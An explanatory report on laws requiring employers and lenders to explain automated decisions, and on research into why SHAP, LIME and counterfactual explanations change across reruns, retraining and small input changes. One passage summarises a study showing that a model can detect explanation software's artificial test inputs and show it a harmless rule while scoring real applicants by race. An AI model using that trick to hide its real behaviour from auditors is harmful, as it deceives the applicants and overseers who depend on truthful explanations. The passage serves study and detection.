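The Illinois Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI in a way that subjects workers to discrimination and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. It also requires employers to tell employees when AI is used for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Byte Back's *Illinois Passes Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Employment Settings* (2024) quotes all three provisions.

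Illinois's civil rights agency proposed detailed notice rules in May 2026. The rules would have required employers to describe how they use AI and what kinds of data they consider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Seyfarth reports that the agency then temporarily withdrew the proposal, but the statute continued to apply. An older Illinois law on video interviews requires employers to explain how the AI works and what it evaluates, according to JD Supra. All of these disclosures describe a system rather than an individual decision.

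One of California's two sets of rules comes from its Civil Rights Council, which has applied the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a lawsuit. These rules do not give Nadia a right to an explanation.

Nadia, a job applicant scored by software, would have to work out whether California's privacy rules apply to her. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a recruiter knows how to interpret Nadia's score, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

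Where these duties apply, Nadia can ask how the software processed her information to generate its output, including the parameters and the output itself. The CJEU requires something similar under the GDPR, and neither requirement covers much about other applicants. The employer must also offer an opt-out or a human appeal. An exception covers hiring software that assesses only ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer who relies on the exception needs evidence that the scores work, but needs no such evidence for the explanations.

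### Colorado's principal reasons

Colorado comes closest to giving applicants reasons for a hiring decision. It passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law dropped many of the old duties, including impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. An employer must announce in advance that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must give a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role. The applicant can then have incorrect data corrected and ask for a human review, if one is commercially reasonable.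 The employer must keep records for at least three years. Only the state can enforce the law, so Nadia could not sue under it.

The law does not explicitly require the description to include reasons. An employer could arguably comply by writing, "Our software scored all applicants, and we rejected those below 3.0." The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, went further and required employers to state the "principal reason(s)" specifically and accurately. In one of its examples, an employer tells a software developer that she missed a promotion because of her performance evaluations over six years and her score on a technical test.

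Under the August draft, an employer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision does not comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could no longer use a tool for decisions in Colorado if the vendor cannot provide the reasons for an individual output. The requirement would rule out software that gives unreliable reasons, but not software that gives similar people different reasons that are accurate. Like Regulation B, the draft would sometimes require the reasons to differ, because employers would have to disclose any factor that led to an automatic rejection.

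Under the draft, an employer that has to send an FCRA notice would comply by adding information about the software and the applicant's rights. In the draft's example, an employer uses software that draws on a consumer report and rejects 77 of 87 applicants. FCRA notices do not explain hiring decisions, so these 77 people might learn less than Nadia would from an employer that had not used a consumer report.

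The department revised the draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, with final rules still pending. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the hearing, sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and that output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw objects that this presumption would apply to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. Employers could rebut it with evidence of an independent review or of "consistently applied hard cut-offs", among other things.

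Both phrases concern decisions, specifically whether the software and the outcome agreed and whether the employer applied the same cutoff to everyone. The statute also mentions "similarly situated consumers", but only to determine whether a business offered someone worse terms than it offered others. An employer could meet all these tests and still give two similar applicants different explanations.

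### Federal action against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them and courts can block them. In April 2026 a federal court halted enforcement of Colorado's 2024 law in a case brought by the AI company xAI, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. Colorado replaced the law less than three weeks later.

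Federal pressure was only part of the reason Colorado replaced its AI Act. Goodwin attributes the replacement to wider concerns about overregulation, which the federal campaign reflected, and to a bipartisan legislative committee that recommended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as its start date. The federal campaign has not visibly changed the rules in New York City, Illinois or California.

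### When an employer has to give a reason

An employer that never explained why it rejected an applicant must do so if the applicant sues for discrimination and has some initial evidence. The Supreme Court set out the usual procedure in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. He then joined a protest that blocked the roads to the company's plant with stalled cars. When the company advertised for mechanics in 1965, Green applied, and it rejected him because of the protest.

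Green first had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company had rejected him, and that it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. The company then had to state a legitimate reason for rejecting him, and it cited the protest. Green could then try to prove that this reason was a pretext for discrimination. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious. Green eventually lost, but lower courts adopted the three steps for hiring, promotion and dismissal cases.

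At the second step, the employer must offer a reason but does not have to prove it. The Supreme Court added in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the reason must be clear and reasonably specific, to give the worker a fair chance to rebut it. It would therefore be risky for the warehouse to say only that its software had given Nadia 2.4. Discrimination law thus has its own explanation duty, though it arises only in court.

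Workers can use changes in an employer's explanation as evidence at the third step. In *EEOC v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (2001), Sears had given different justifications at different times for not hiring Francisco Santana, a Hispanic applicant. A federal appeals court held that this inconsistency was in itself evidence of pretext. A jury may suspect that an employer with an honest reason would have kept to it.

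Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), jurors who disbelieve the employer's reason may find discrimination but do not have to. Employers can also add a second reason without contradicting the first. In *Tidwell v. Carter Products* (1998), a company first attributed a man's dismissal to staff cuts and later also cited his performance. The appeals court held that a possible second reason did not prove the first one false.

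In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. The order does not reduce the legal risk for employers who change their stated reasons for a decision, because pretext cases concern intentional discrimination and workers can bring them without the government's help.

### Software that changes its story

Suppose the warehouse tells Nadia that it rejected her mainly because of her short experience as a supervisor. She files a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles these cases. To prepare a reply, the employer's lawyers run the explanation software again, and it now ranks her frequent job changes first. By the time of the trial, the vendor has retrained the model, and the employer's expert uses a different explanation method and gets a third reason, a gap in her employment.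 The jury hears three different reasons for the rejection, even though nobody has lied.

The explanations changed because rerunning the explanation method, retraining the model and switching to another method each produced different reasons. To the jury, all of these look like an employer changing its story. An expert could testify about random sampling, but that would concede that the first letter was unreliable. The warehouse could have avoided this by saving the first explanation and the model behind it.

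Saving the explanation does not help the employer if it was false. Nadia's lawyers can seek access to the model before trial and have their own expert test it. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a worker's initial case, together with evidence that the employer's stated reason was false, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

Many courts accept a mistaken reason if the employer honestly believed it. It is unclear how this would apply to automated decisions. A recruiter may sincerely believe the SHAP explanation of Nadia's score, but if the recruiter read it only after the software had rejected her, that belief cannot have been the reason for the rejection.

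The vendor may also have to account for the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the company that makes the screening software. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 the judge let the applicants' claims under California's discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates the software from that state. If an employer and its vendor each explain the same rejection, their accounts can contradict each other, as the credit agency's score and profile did in the Austrian phone contract case. Nadia would then find it harder to argue that the employer changed its explanation, but she could use one account to challenge the other.

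### Other applicants as evidence

In discrimination cases, a comparator is someone whose treatment a worker compares with her own. Suppose the warehouse says it rejected Nadia because she has only 18 months' experience, but it interviews Owen, who has 17 months' and belongs to a different ethnic group. Nadia can argue that her experience was not the real reason. Courts disagree about how similar a worker and her comparator must be. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), one appeals court required them to be similar "in all material respects".

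A test of input stability would check for a different pattern, in which the warehouse rejects both applicants but gives Nadia's experience as the main reason for her rejection and Owen's job changes as the main reason for his. The warehouse has not treated Owen better, so he is a poor comparator. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a case about a job transfer, the Supreme Court required some harm to the terms or conditions of employment. A different rejection letter seems unlikely to meet that requirement if the warehouse would have rejected Nadia anyway.

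Nadia could still use Owen's letter as evidence. If his experience was just as short and the employer didn't mention it, perhaps hers didn't matter much either. But if experience and job changes counted almost equally for both applicants, as savings and income did for Maria and Jonas, the employer has a good answer to that argument.

Stable explanations can help the worker. Suppose the software lists short experience as the main weakness of both Nadia and Owen, but the warehouse interviews only Owen. The matching explanations make it easier for Nadia to show that the employer treated the same weakness differently.

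An unstable explanation could matter more in court if it changes with the applicant's name. Nadia's expert could resubmit her application with only the name changed, to one that suggests a different ethnic background. If the score stays the same but the main reason changes, the expert should first rerun the original application several times to rule out random sampling as the cause. If the original always produces the same reason, the name has affected either the model or the explanation software. A jury might take this seriously because the law forbids employers to act on ethnicity, but it would probably not care if an extra week of experience had the same effect.

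The rules on shifting reasons give employers a motive to say little, since an employer that gives no reason before a lawsuit has no earlier reason to contradict. Colorado's August draft would require many employers to give notice of their specific reasons within 30 days. Applicants could not sue under the Colorado law, but they could probably use the notice as evidence in a discrimination case. If the employer's software produced a different reason a year later, the employer would have to explain the difference.

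## Why explanations change under small input changes, and how often

Maria's bank has to know why her letter differs from Jonas's before it can tell whether it has a legal problem. Both letters are in doubt if the difference comes from a random draw in the explanation software, but both can be true if it comes from a jump in the scoring model's output. The causes arise at different steps, and the bank can remove only some of them.

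| Cause | Where it enters | What it mainly breaks | Can the bank remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Running LIME or approximate SHAP | Rerun reproducibility | Mostly, with more samples or an exact calculation |
| Choice of baseline or encoding | Setting up the explanation software | Method agreement | It can make one choice for everybody, but no choice is neutral |
| Correlated inputs | Training the model and dividing the credit | Retraining stability, sometimes input stability | Partly, by grouping the inputs |
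| Ranking and cutoff | Turning numbers into a list of reasons | Input stability | Partly, by naming near-ties |
| A model that changes sharply | The model itself | Input stability | Only by changing the model |
| Retraining | Updating the model | Retraining stability | Not for new decisions, but it can keep the old model for old ones |

### Random draws

LIME relies on randomly altered cases. Approximate versions of SHAP try a random selection of input combinations, and often use a random sample of past customers as the baseline. Another draw gives slightly different numbers and can reverse the order of two reasons with close scores. When the bank uses one draw to explain Maria's decision and another to explain Jonas's, this failure of rerun reproducibility looks just like input instability.

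Taking more samples reduces the error, but halving it requires about four times as many. For models made of decision trees, software can calculate the SHAP values exactly, without sampling combinations.

Programs that search for counterfactuals can have a similar problem. DiCE starts from a random point and improves its answer step by step. Sovrano and colleagues attribute its instability partly to the search problem having many separate good solutions, so the program may reach a different one each time.

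In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared sampling error with the effect of retraining. They trained a neural network to recognize breast cancer from 30 measurements, then explained it 20 times with SHAP, using a new random sample of 50 patients as the baseline each time. The order of importance was unstable for about 11% of the 435 pairs of measurements, and for 4% when each sample had 200 patients. When they instead trained 20 networks from different random starting points, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

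Sampling was a minor cause in that experiment, but the researchers ranked the measurements by their average importance across many patients. Averaging cancels out some of the noise, so an explanation for a single person can be less reliable.

### Baselines and encodings

The linear example has so far compared Maria with the average applicant, who has €9,000 in savings and earns €49,990. Suppose the bank instead compares her with applicants who only just passed, and who on average have €7,000 in savings and earn €43,990. Maria's savings now contribute 2 × (3 − 7) = −8.00 points and her income 38 − 43.99 = −5.99. Jonas gets −7.98 and −5.99. Savings now lower both scores by about 2 points more than income does, so the two letters match.

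The near-tie now affects other applicants instead. An applicant with Maria's income and €4,000 in savings gets −6.00 for savings and −5.99 for income, and ten more euros in savings would reverse the order. The bank can avoid disagreement between baselines by using the same one for everybody, but every baseline leaves some applicants close to a tie.

The way a lender encodes its data can also change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a lender rejects. Most of the other applicants are older, so her age stands out and SHAP ranks it high. If the lender keeps the same model but first sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above", Ann falls into the same group as most other applicants, and her age seems to matter much less.

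The researchers tested this on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age fell from first to fifth place in the importance ranking when they grouped ages into 12 bands for the explanation without changing the model. When they also retrained the model on the banded data, age moved by up to 20 places for some people. In a dataset on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into a single category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero. The contributions still added up to the original prediction for about 98% of people, so an auditor who checked only the predictions would hardly notice the change.

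None of this is strictly input instability, because the person's data stay the same. But bands do affect input stability, since a birthday changes nothing unless it moves the person into a new band, when it can change a lot, as with savings on the bank's scorecard.

### Correlated inputs and retraining

People with high salaries tend to get high bonuses, so a model can often predict default about equally well from either. Caraker and colleagues describe how this affects XGBoost, a widely used program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses salary, it captures most of the information that salary and bonus share, leaving later trees little to learn from the bonus. XGBoost usually trains each tree on a random part of the data, so chance can determine which of the two is credited with the prediction. The resulting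 models are about equally accurate, which makes this a case of model multiplicity.

SHAP can describe each of these models correctly, so better explanation software would not solve the problem. Removing the random choices from training works only until the training data changes. Without random selection, 50 XGBoost models were identical, but the order of some inputs became unstable again when the researchers trained each model on a different 80% of the data. A bank gets the same effect whenever it adds new customers to its training data.

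To see what this would do to adverse action notices, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and three unrelated inputs. They trained 25 models that differed only by chance and looked at 6,602 refused applicants. For 43.2% of them, the main reason for the refusal depended on which model the lender used, and for 71.8%, the top two reasons did. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

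These figures are probably too high for an ordinary lender. The researchers built the data to contain strong correlations. They apparently counted a person whenever any of the 25 models disagreed, so a single retraining would change fewer letters. Many lenders would also use the same reason code for salary and bonus.

The researchers found mixed results on real credit data. In the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, job type and telephone ownership swapped places in the importance ranking 40% of the time across five models. In 32,581 loans from the platform Lending Club, they found no unstable pairs. A borrower's age and length of credit history were strongly correlated, but age mattered about three times as much, and correlated inputs swap places only if they are about equally important.

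*The Attribution Impossibility* also reports a survey of 77 public datasets. In 68% of them, at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped places in the importance ranking in more than a tenth of 20 retrained models. That pair may rank too low for an applicant to see. The survey also ranks inputs by their average importance, so the 68% is not the share of people whose reasons would change.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, in data on credit card defaults in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest variables kept similar SHAP ranks across models, and most of the instability was among the variables in between. The paper advises against treating a variable as a consistent driver of decisions if its rank is high but unstable, and recommends that lenders check such variables before using them in explanations to customers.

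Correlated inputs can also make explanations unstable while the model stays the same. SHAP contributions have to add up. Suppose salary and bonus together cost an applicant 20 points, and a small change in her application shifts one point of the blame from salary to bonus. If the total stays at 20, the gap between them changes by two points, which makes a change of order more likely. For a group of $m$ inputs whose contributions have variance $\sigma^2$ and always add up to the same total, Caraker and colleagues show that the difference between any two contributions has variance

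$$2\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{m}{m-1},$$

compared with $2\sigma^2$ if the contributions varied independently. The variance doubles for a pair and rises by half for a group of three, while for large groups the effect almost disappears. Real applications will not keep the total exactly constant, so this is only a rough guide.

### Near-ties and jumps in the model

Near-ties and cutoffs turn tiny numerical changes into visible ones, as they did in Maria's and Ruth's letters. If the model itself gives very different results for two similar applicants, the bank could train one whose results change more gradually, though this might make it less accurate. The bank cannot fix the problem in the explanation software without making the explanation less faithful to the model.

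Counterfactuals depend on what the model does in two places, at the applicant's present position and at the one she hopes to reach. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable around the input if the same advice works for everybody in some region around the applicant. In symbols, let $f$ be the score, $t$ the pass mark, $x_0$ Maria's data and $x_C$ the data with which she would have got the loan. The advice is the change $x_C - x_0$, and the region is a box around $x_0$ in which every applicant $x$ satisfies

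$$f(x) < t \le f(x + (x_C - x_0)).$$

Even in the linear model, that box can be tiny. The bank tells Maria that she would have got the loan with €10,000 in savings, which is €7,000 more than she has. The extra savings would raise her score from 36.01 to 50.01, and the same increase would be enough for Jonas. But someone with the same income and €2,990 in savings who also saved another €7,000 would reach only 49.99, and the bank would still refuse the loan. Advice that asks for the smallest possible change leaves almost no margin. If the bank recommended saving another €8,000 instead, the advice would work for people with the same income and as little as about €2,000 in savings.

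More complicated models can have irregular boundaries between approval and refusal. Günther and colleagues show a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which an applicant who follows the advice and then goes a little further is refused again. The advice from their decision tree for German loan data is much more consistent. Applicants who are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have saved less than 100 Deutschmarks all get the same advice, to raise their savings to that amount. Researchers seem to have counted regions where the same advice works far less often than changes in feature attributions, so it is hard to say how many applicants get advice that would also work for their neighbours.

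### Early tests

In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested existing explanation methods by searching for the nearby input that changed the explanation most, and concluded that the methods did poorly. Their figures show how unstable explanations can get, but not how often an ordinary applicant would run into the problem.

Two years later, Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could fool LIME and SHAP. LIME changes each input independently, and the common version of SHAP mixes Maria's data with other customers', so both produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The lender can build a model that detects these impossible applicants and scores them with a harmless rule, while using race to score real ones. The explanation software tests the model mostly on impossible applicants, so it reports the harmless rule. Such a lender might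 do very well on a stability test, since the software could name the same harmless factor for everybody.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanation methods agree with each other. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all of them said they check whether the methods rank the same inputs highest, in the same order, and agree on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, rather than comparing the methods' numbers directly.

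The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to data on criminal defendants and loan applicants, as well as to news texts and images. They used enough samples that random sampling could explain little of the disagreement between methods. On the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, German Credit, which has 20 inputs compared with seven in the defendant data, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up survey, people either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

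Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. In the linear example, LIME correctly shows that €1,000 more in savings adds twice as many points as €1,000 more in income, while SHAP correctly shows that Maria's savings and income each lowered her score by almost exactly the same number of points.

### 64,800 edited texts

Zhang and colleagues published the largest of the recent tests in April 2026. To explain a model's classification of a text, they delete one word at a time and record how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls. The top word is the one whose removal lowers confidence the most. They then edit the text, repeat the procedure, and count a flip if the top word has changed.

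The experiment used six kinds of edit: swapping neighbouring letters, deleting letters, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. Each edit except translation affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the letters or words. With 200 texts from each of three datasets, six models, and 18 combinations of edit and strength, there were 64,800 cases.

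Two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read a whole text at once and are often used to sort documents. Their average flip rate was 0.470, meaning the top word changed in nearly half of the cases. The other four are decoders, the kind of model behind chatbots, and their average was 0.125, which is 73.4% lower. The largest decoder, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had a flip rate of 0.083.

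The average hides large differences between the edits:

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms, or translation and back | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |

Explanations hardly ever flipped when an edit preserved the meaning. Most flips came from edits that can change what a text means. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" is a small edit, but a good explanation should change.

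The researchers found that flips also occur when the model's answer stays the same. BERT's flip rate in those cases was still 0.471. But a model can give the same answer for a different reason. If a film review is "awful and boring" and an edit removes "awful", the model may still call the review negative, now because of "boring". That counts as a flip even though the new explanation is correct.

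Every top word in this experiment is correct in a narrow sense: removing it would affect the model's output more than removing any other single word. The procedure uses no random sampling, so the flips reflect the models' behavior more than faulty explanation software. When the researchers tried LIME on 180 of the BERT cases, it flipped more often, at a rate of 0.744 compared with 0.589. LIME's random sampling may account for some of that difference.

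The comparison between encoders and decoders also calls for caution. The decoders were at least 56 times as large, so their better results may come from their size, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers' formula also identifies the top word by its position. If their software does the same, deleting an earlier word could count as a flip even though the same word stayed on top. They also break ties by rule, such as choosing the leftmost word. A model so confident that no single deletion affects it could then keep the first word on top every time and look very stable.

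The texts were film reviews and news articles, so the 0.470 is not an estimate for credit or hiring decisions.

### Credit and employment data

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested LIME and SHAP on a neural network, using data from a bank and data on home equity credit lines. On average, both had robustness scores below 0.50, which the paper describes as high instability. DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through the layers of the network, did much better. The researchers left LIME and SHAP out of the rest of their study.

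The stability of an explanation depends on the model as well as the explanation method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) uses an index that is higher for more stable explanations. With LIME on German Credit, the index was 0.791 for a random forest and 0.636 for LightGBM, which builds trees in sequence like XGBoost. On data about which employees leave their jobs, it was 0.745 for a random forest and 0.669 for XGBoost. A lender cannot work out from either paper's scores how many letters would change, but the scores suggest that choosing a different model could make its explanations more stable.

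### FinRegLab's test of tools for credit denials

The study closest to what lenders do comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, and professors at Stanford's business school. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools from five companies and four open-source tools on models they had trained with real US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They treated an applicant as rejected if the model predicted a risk of default above 10%. For each of 3,000 rejected credit card applicants, they used each tool to identify the four inputs that contributed most to the rejection.

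The researchers first checked whether the tools were right. For each rejected applicant, they looked for another person who closely matched her on the four inputs. If those inputs explained the rejection, the model should usually have rejected the other person too. Complex models accepted 4% of these people when the inputs came from the best group of tools, 28% when they came from tools that used LIME, and 33% when the researchers picked four inputs at random. LIME was therefore not much better than chance by this measure.

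All the tools in the best group used SHAP and picked the inputs that raised the predicted risk most. Other SHAP tools picked the largest contributions, whether they raised or lowered the risk, and did worse. That is unsurprising, since such a tool can name something that helped the applicant as a reason for rejecting her. Two lenders with the same model and the same SHAP values could send different rejection letters because of this one setting.

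The study then measured how many of the four inputs two tools had in common, on average:

| Tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, related inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| All nine tools | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Complex models often contain several versions of the same information, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 or 90 days late. One explanation tool may pick the 30-day version and another the 60-day version, though a lender would probably describe both in the same words. Blattner and colleagues conclude that accounting for such families of related variables, and for correlations, removes most of the disagreement between the good tools.

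Their numbers only partly support this. With 14 groups based on the type of information, the good tools still disagreed about nearly two of the four reasons. Agreement rose to 3.1 of the four when the researchers grouped inputs only by product, such as mortgages or credit cards, but that left just four groups. For logistic regression, the LIME tools then agreed with each other more than the good SHAP tools did, so groups this broad hardly distinguish good tools from bad ones. "Credit cards" would also be far too vague a reason for refusing credit.

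The researchers also changed the model while keeping the tool the same. The inputs identified by the good SHAP tools overlapped by about 30% between XGBoost and a complex neural network, and by 25% between XGBoost and logistic regression. Switching to another kind of model is a bigger change than retraining. The researchers do not regard low overlap as a fault in itself. If two models reject someone for different reasons, a good tool should report different reasons.

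In a separate task, companies had to suggest changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. On average, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants with logistic regression, but only 27% with the complex neural network. One tool reached 98% with XGBoost, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that some tools can reliably find inputs related to a rejection, even in complex models, but that no tool is best for every task and lenders have to choose and set them up carefully. They could not test reason codes because the credit bureau had hidden some of the input names. They also could not know the true reasons, so they could compare the tools only with each other and with benchmarks such as random choice.

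The study did not measure input stability. The researchers matched each rejected applicant with a similar person, but checked only whether the model had rejected that person too. If they had also run the tools on the similar people who were rejected, they could have counted how often the two people in a pair get different reasons. They would still have needed to check whether the model had treated the two people in each pair differently.

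## Proofs that stability conflicts with other goals

Researchers have proved that, for some models, no explanation can be stable and also meet another goal people have for it. If a lender with such a model finds that its explanations are unstable, better explanation software can't make them stable while also meeting that other goal. Whether this should worry a particular lender depends on the other goal and on the lender's model.

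The conflict is easiest to show for a model whose score jumps. On the bank's scorecard, an applicant gets 8 more points as soon as her savings reach €3,005. SHAP contributions add up to the gap between her score and the average, so their sum must also jump by 8 points, even if she has saved only one more cent. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that any explanation that meaningfully tracks such a model's behaviour must also jump. The proof has to exclude explanations that never change. For such models, input stability conflicts with faithfulness, which the CJEU protects with the words "actually applied". The result does not cover models whose scores change gradually, and the paper does not claim that reliable explanations are impossible in general.

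### Useful advice and stable advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some continuous models, no feature attribution can be both stable and useful as advice.

They treat an attribution $\varphi(x)$ as a direction, meaning which inputs the person $x$ should raise or lower, and in what proportion. Counterfactuals count as well, because the difference between the suggested data and the person's own data is also a direction. Each person can change her data by a distance of at most $\delta$. Let $T(x)$ be the set of all points that she can reach and that would give her a good enough outcome. A method is recourse sensitive if, for everyone who has at least one such point,

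$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x).$$

The explanation has to point directly to a change that would work. If several changes would work, it can point to any of them, and if no change would work for a person, the explanation can be anything.

The stability condition is just as mild, since it only requires the attribution to be continuous. The attribution may change quickly but must not jump. Limiting the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed would be stricter, because that ratio grows without bound near a jump.

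The paper's running example is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Let $x$ be how much brighter the background is than the person, and suppose the website accepts photos with $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$. The user can change $x$ by at most 1.2.

At $x = -0.5$, the user can reach −1 but not 1, which is 1.5 away, so the attribution must be negative. At $x = 0.5$, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so it must be positive. The attribution cannot be zero anywhere in between, because zero would mean leaving the photo as it is, and every user with a rejected photo can reach −1 (if $x \le 0.2$) or 1 (if $x \ge -0.2$). A continuous function cannot go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so the attribution has to jump somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2.

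A counterfactual that always uses the nearest acceptable photo jumps at $x = 0$. At $x = -0.01$ the advice is to darken the background by 0.99, and at $x = 0.01$ it is to brighten it by 0.99. The ratio of the change in advice to the change in the photo is 1.98 / 0.02 = 99, and it rises to 999 for photos at −0.001 and 0.001.

The conflict arises only when the limit on how far users can move is at least 1 but less than 2. If the limit were 0.8, users near the middle could reach neither end, so the attribution could pass through zero there without failing anyone. If it were 2 or more, every user could reach either end, and "darken the background" would work for all of them.

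Fokkema and colleagues show that for any positive limit, and for almost any goal that depends only on the model's output, some continuous model produces this conflict. Counterfactual methods that find the nearest solution always give workable advice, so on such a model their advice must change abruptly at some point. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over random points near the input, is always continuous, so its advice must sometimes fail. For the model $f(x) = x^2$ it gives $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, although a move in either direction would raise the output.

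That zero correctly describes the model's slope at that point. The theorem therefore does not show that stability conflicts with faithfulness, although a stable and accurate explanation can still be useless as advice.

This problem can also arise under a more ordinary acceptance rule. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has at least €10,000 in savings or earns at least €52,000, and applicants can change their finances by at most €7,000 in total. Maria, who has €3,000 and earns €38,000, can get the loan only by saving €7,000 more. Peter, who has €1,000 and earns €45,000, can get it only by earning €7,000 more. Saving would remain Maria's only option as her income rose towards €45,000, and earning more would remain Peter's as his savings rose towards €3,000. Both would end up with €3,000 in savings and an income of €45,000, where advice that had changed without any jumps would have to recommend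 only saving and also only earning more, which is impossible.

### Models that allow both

The conflict disappears if the set of acceptable applicants is convex, meaning that everyone on a straight line between two acceptable applicants is also acceptable. The nearest acceptable point is then unique and moves gradually as the applicant's data change. Linear models always produce a convex set. The bank's "savings or income" rule does not, because someone halfway between a saver and a high earner may have too little of both.

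In the linear example, Maria needs 13.99 more points and Jonas needs 13.97. The smallest change that would get Maria accepted is €5,596 more in savings and €2,798 more in income. For Jonas, it is €5,588 and €2,794. Letters recommending these changes would be nearly identical, and following them would get both applicants accepted. The bank could instead have advised each of them to save about €7,000 more. If it told Maria to save more and Jonas to earn more, that difference was the bank's choice and not a mathematical necessity.

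For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest changing what the explanation contains. The bank could list every option instead of picking one. An applicant with €3,000 in savings and an income of €45,000 would then see both "save more" and "earn more", and her list would share at least one item with the list of any applicant in a very similar position. The list would still change when a new option came within reach, but never entirely. An explanation can also use a more abstract feature. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected photo, whether its background is slightly too dark or slightly too bright.

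They also consider accepting the jumps, which in many settings occur only at isolated points or along thin boundaries. They find this unsatisfactory because everyone close to such a boundary has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. They would favour recourse over stability if an organization had to choose between them.

The law usually leaves that choice open. Explanations are partly meant to help people get a better decision next time, but Regulation B does not require a lender's reasons to work as advice. This theorem does not apply to a lender that gives accurate and stable reasons without promising that acting on them will lead to a loan.

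The theorem also proves only that problematic models exist, not that a given lender's model is one of them. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks, to be problematic, but they did not count how many applicants would be affected. A lender can investigate this for its own model, and Fokkema and colleagues provide an exact test for cases where people can change only one input.

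### A ranking that survives retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility*, in which Caraker and colleagues reported their retraining experiments, takes its name from a theorem about retraining stability. It concerns rankings of a model's inputs by importance and uses these definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts salary above bonus whenever the model gives salary more importance.
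- It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, without ties.

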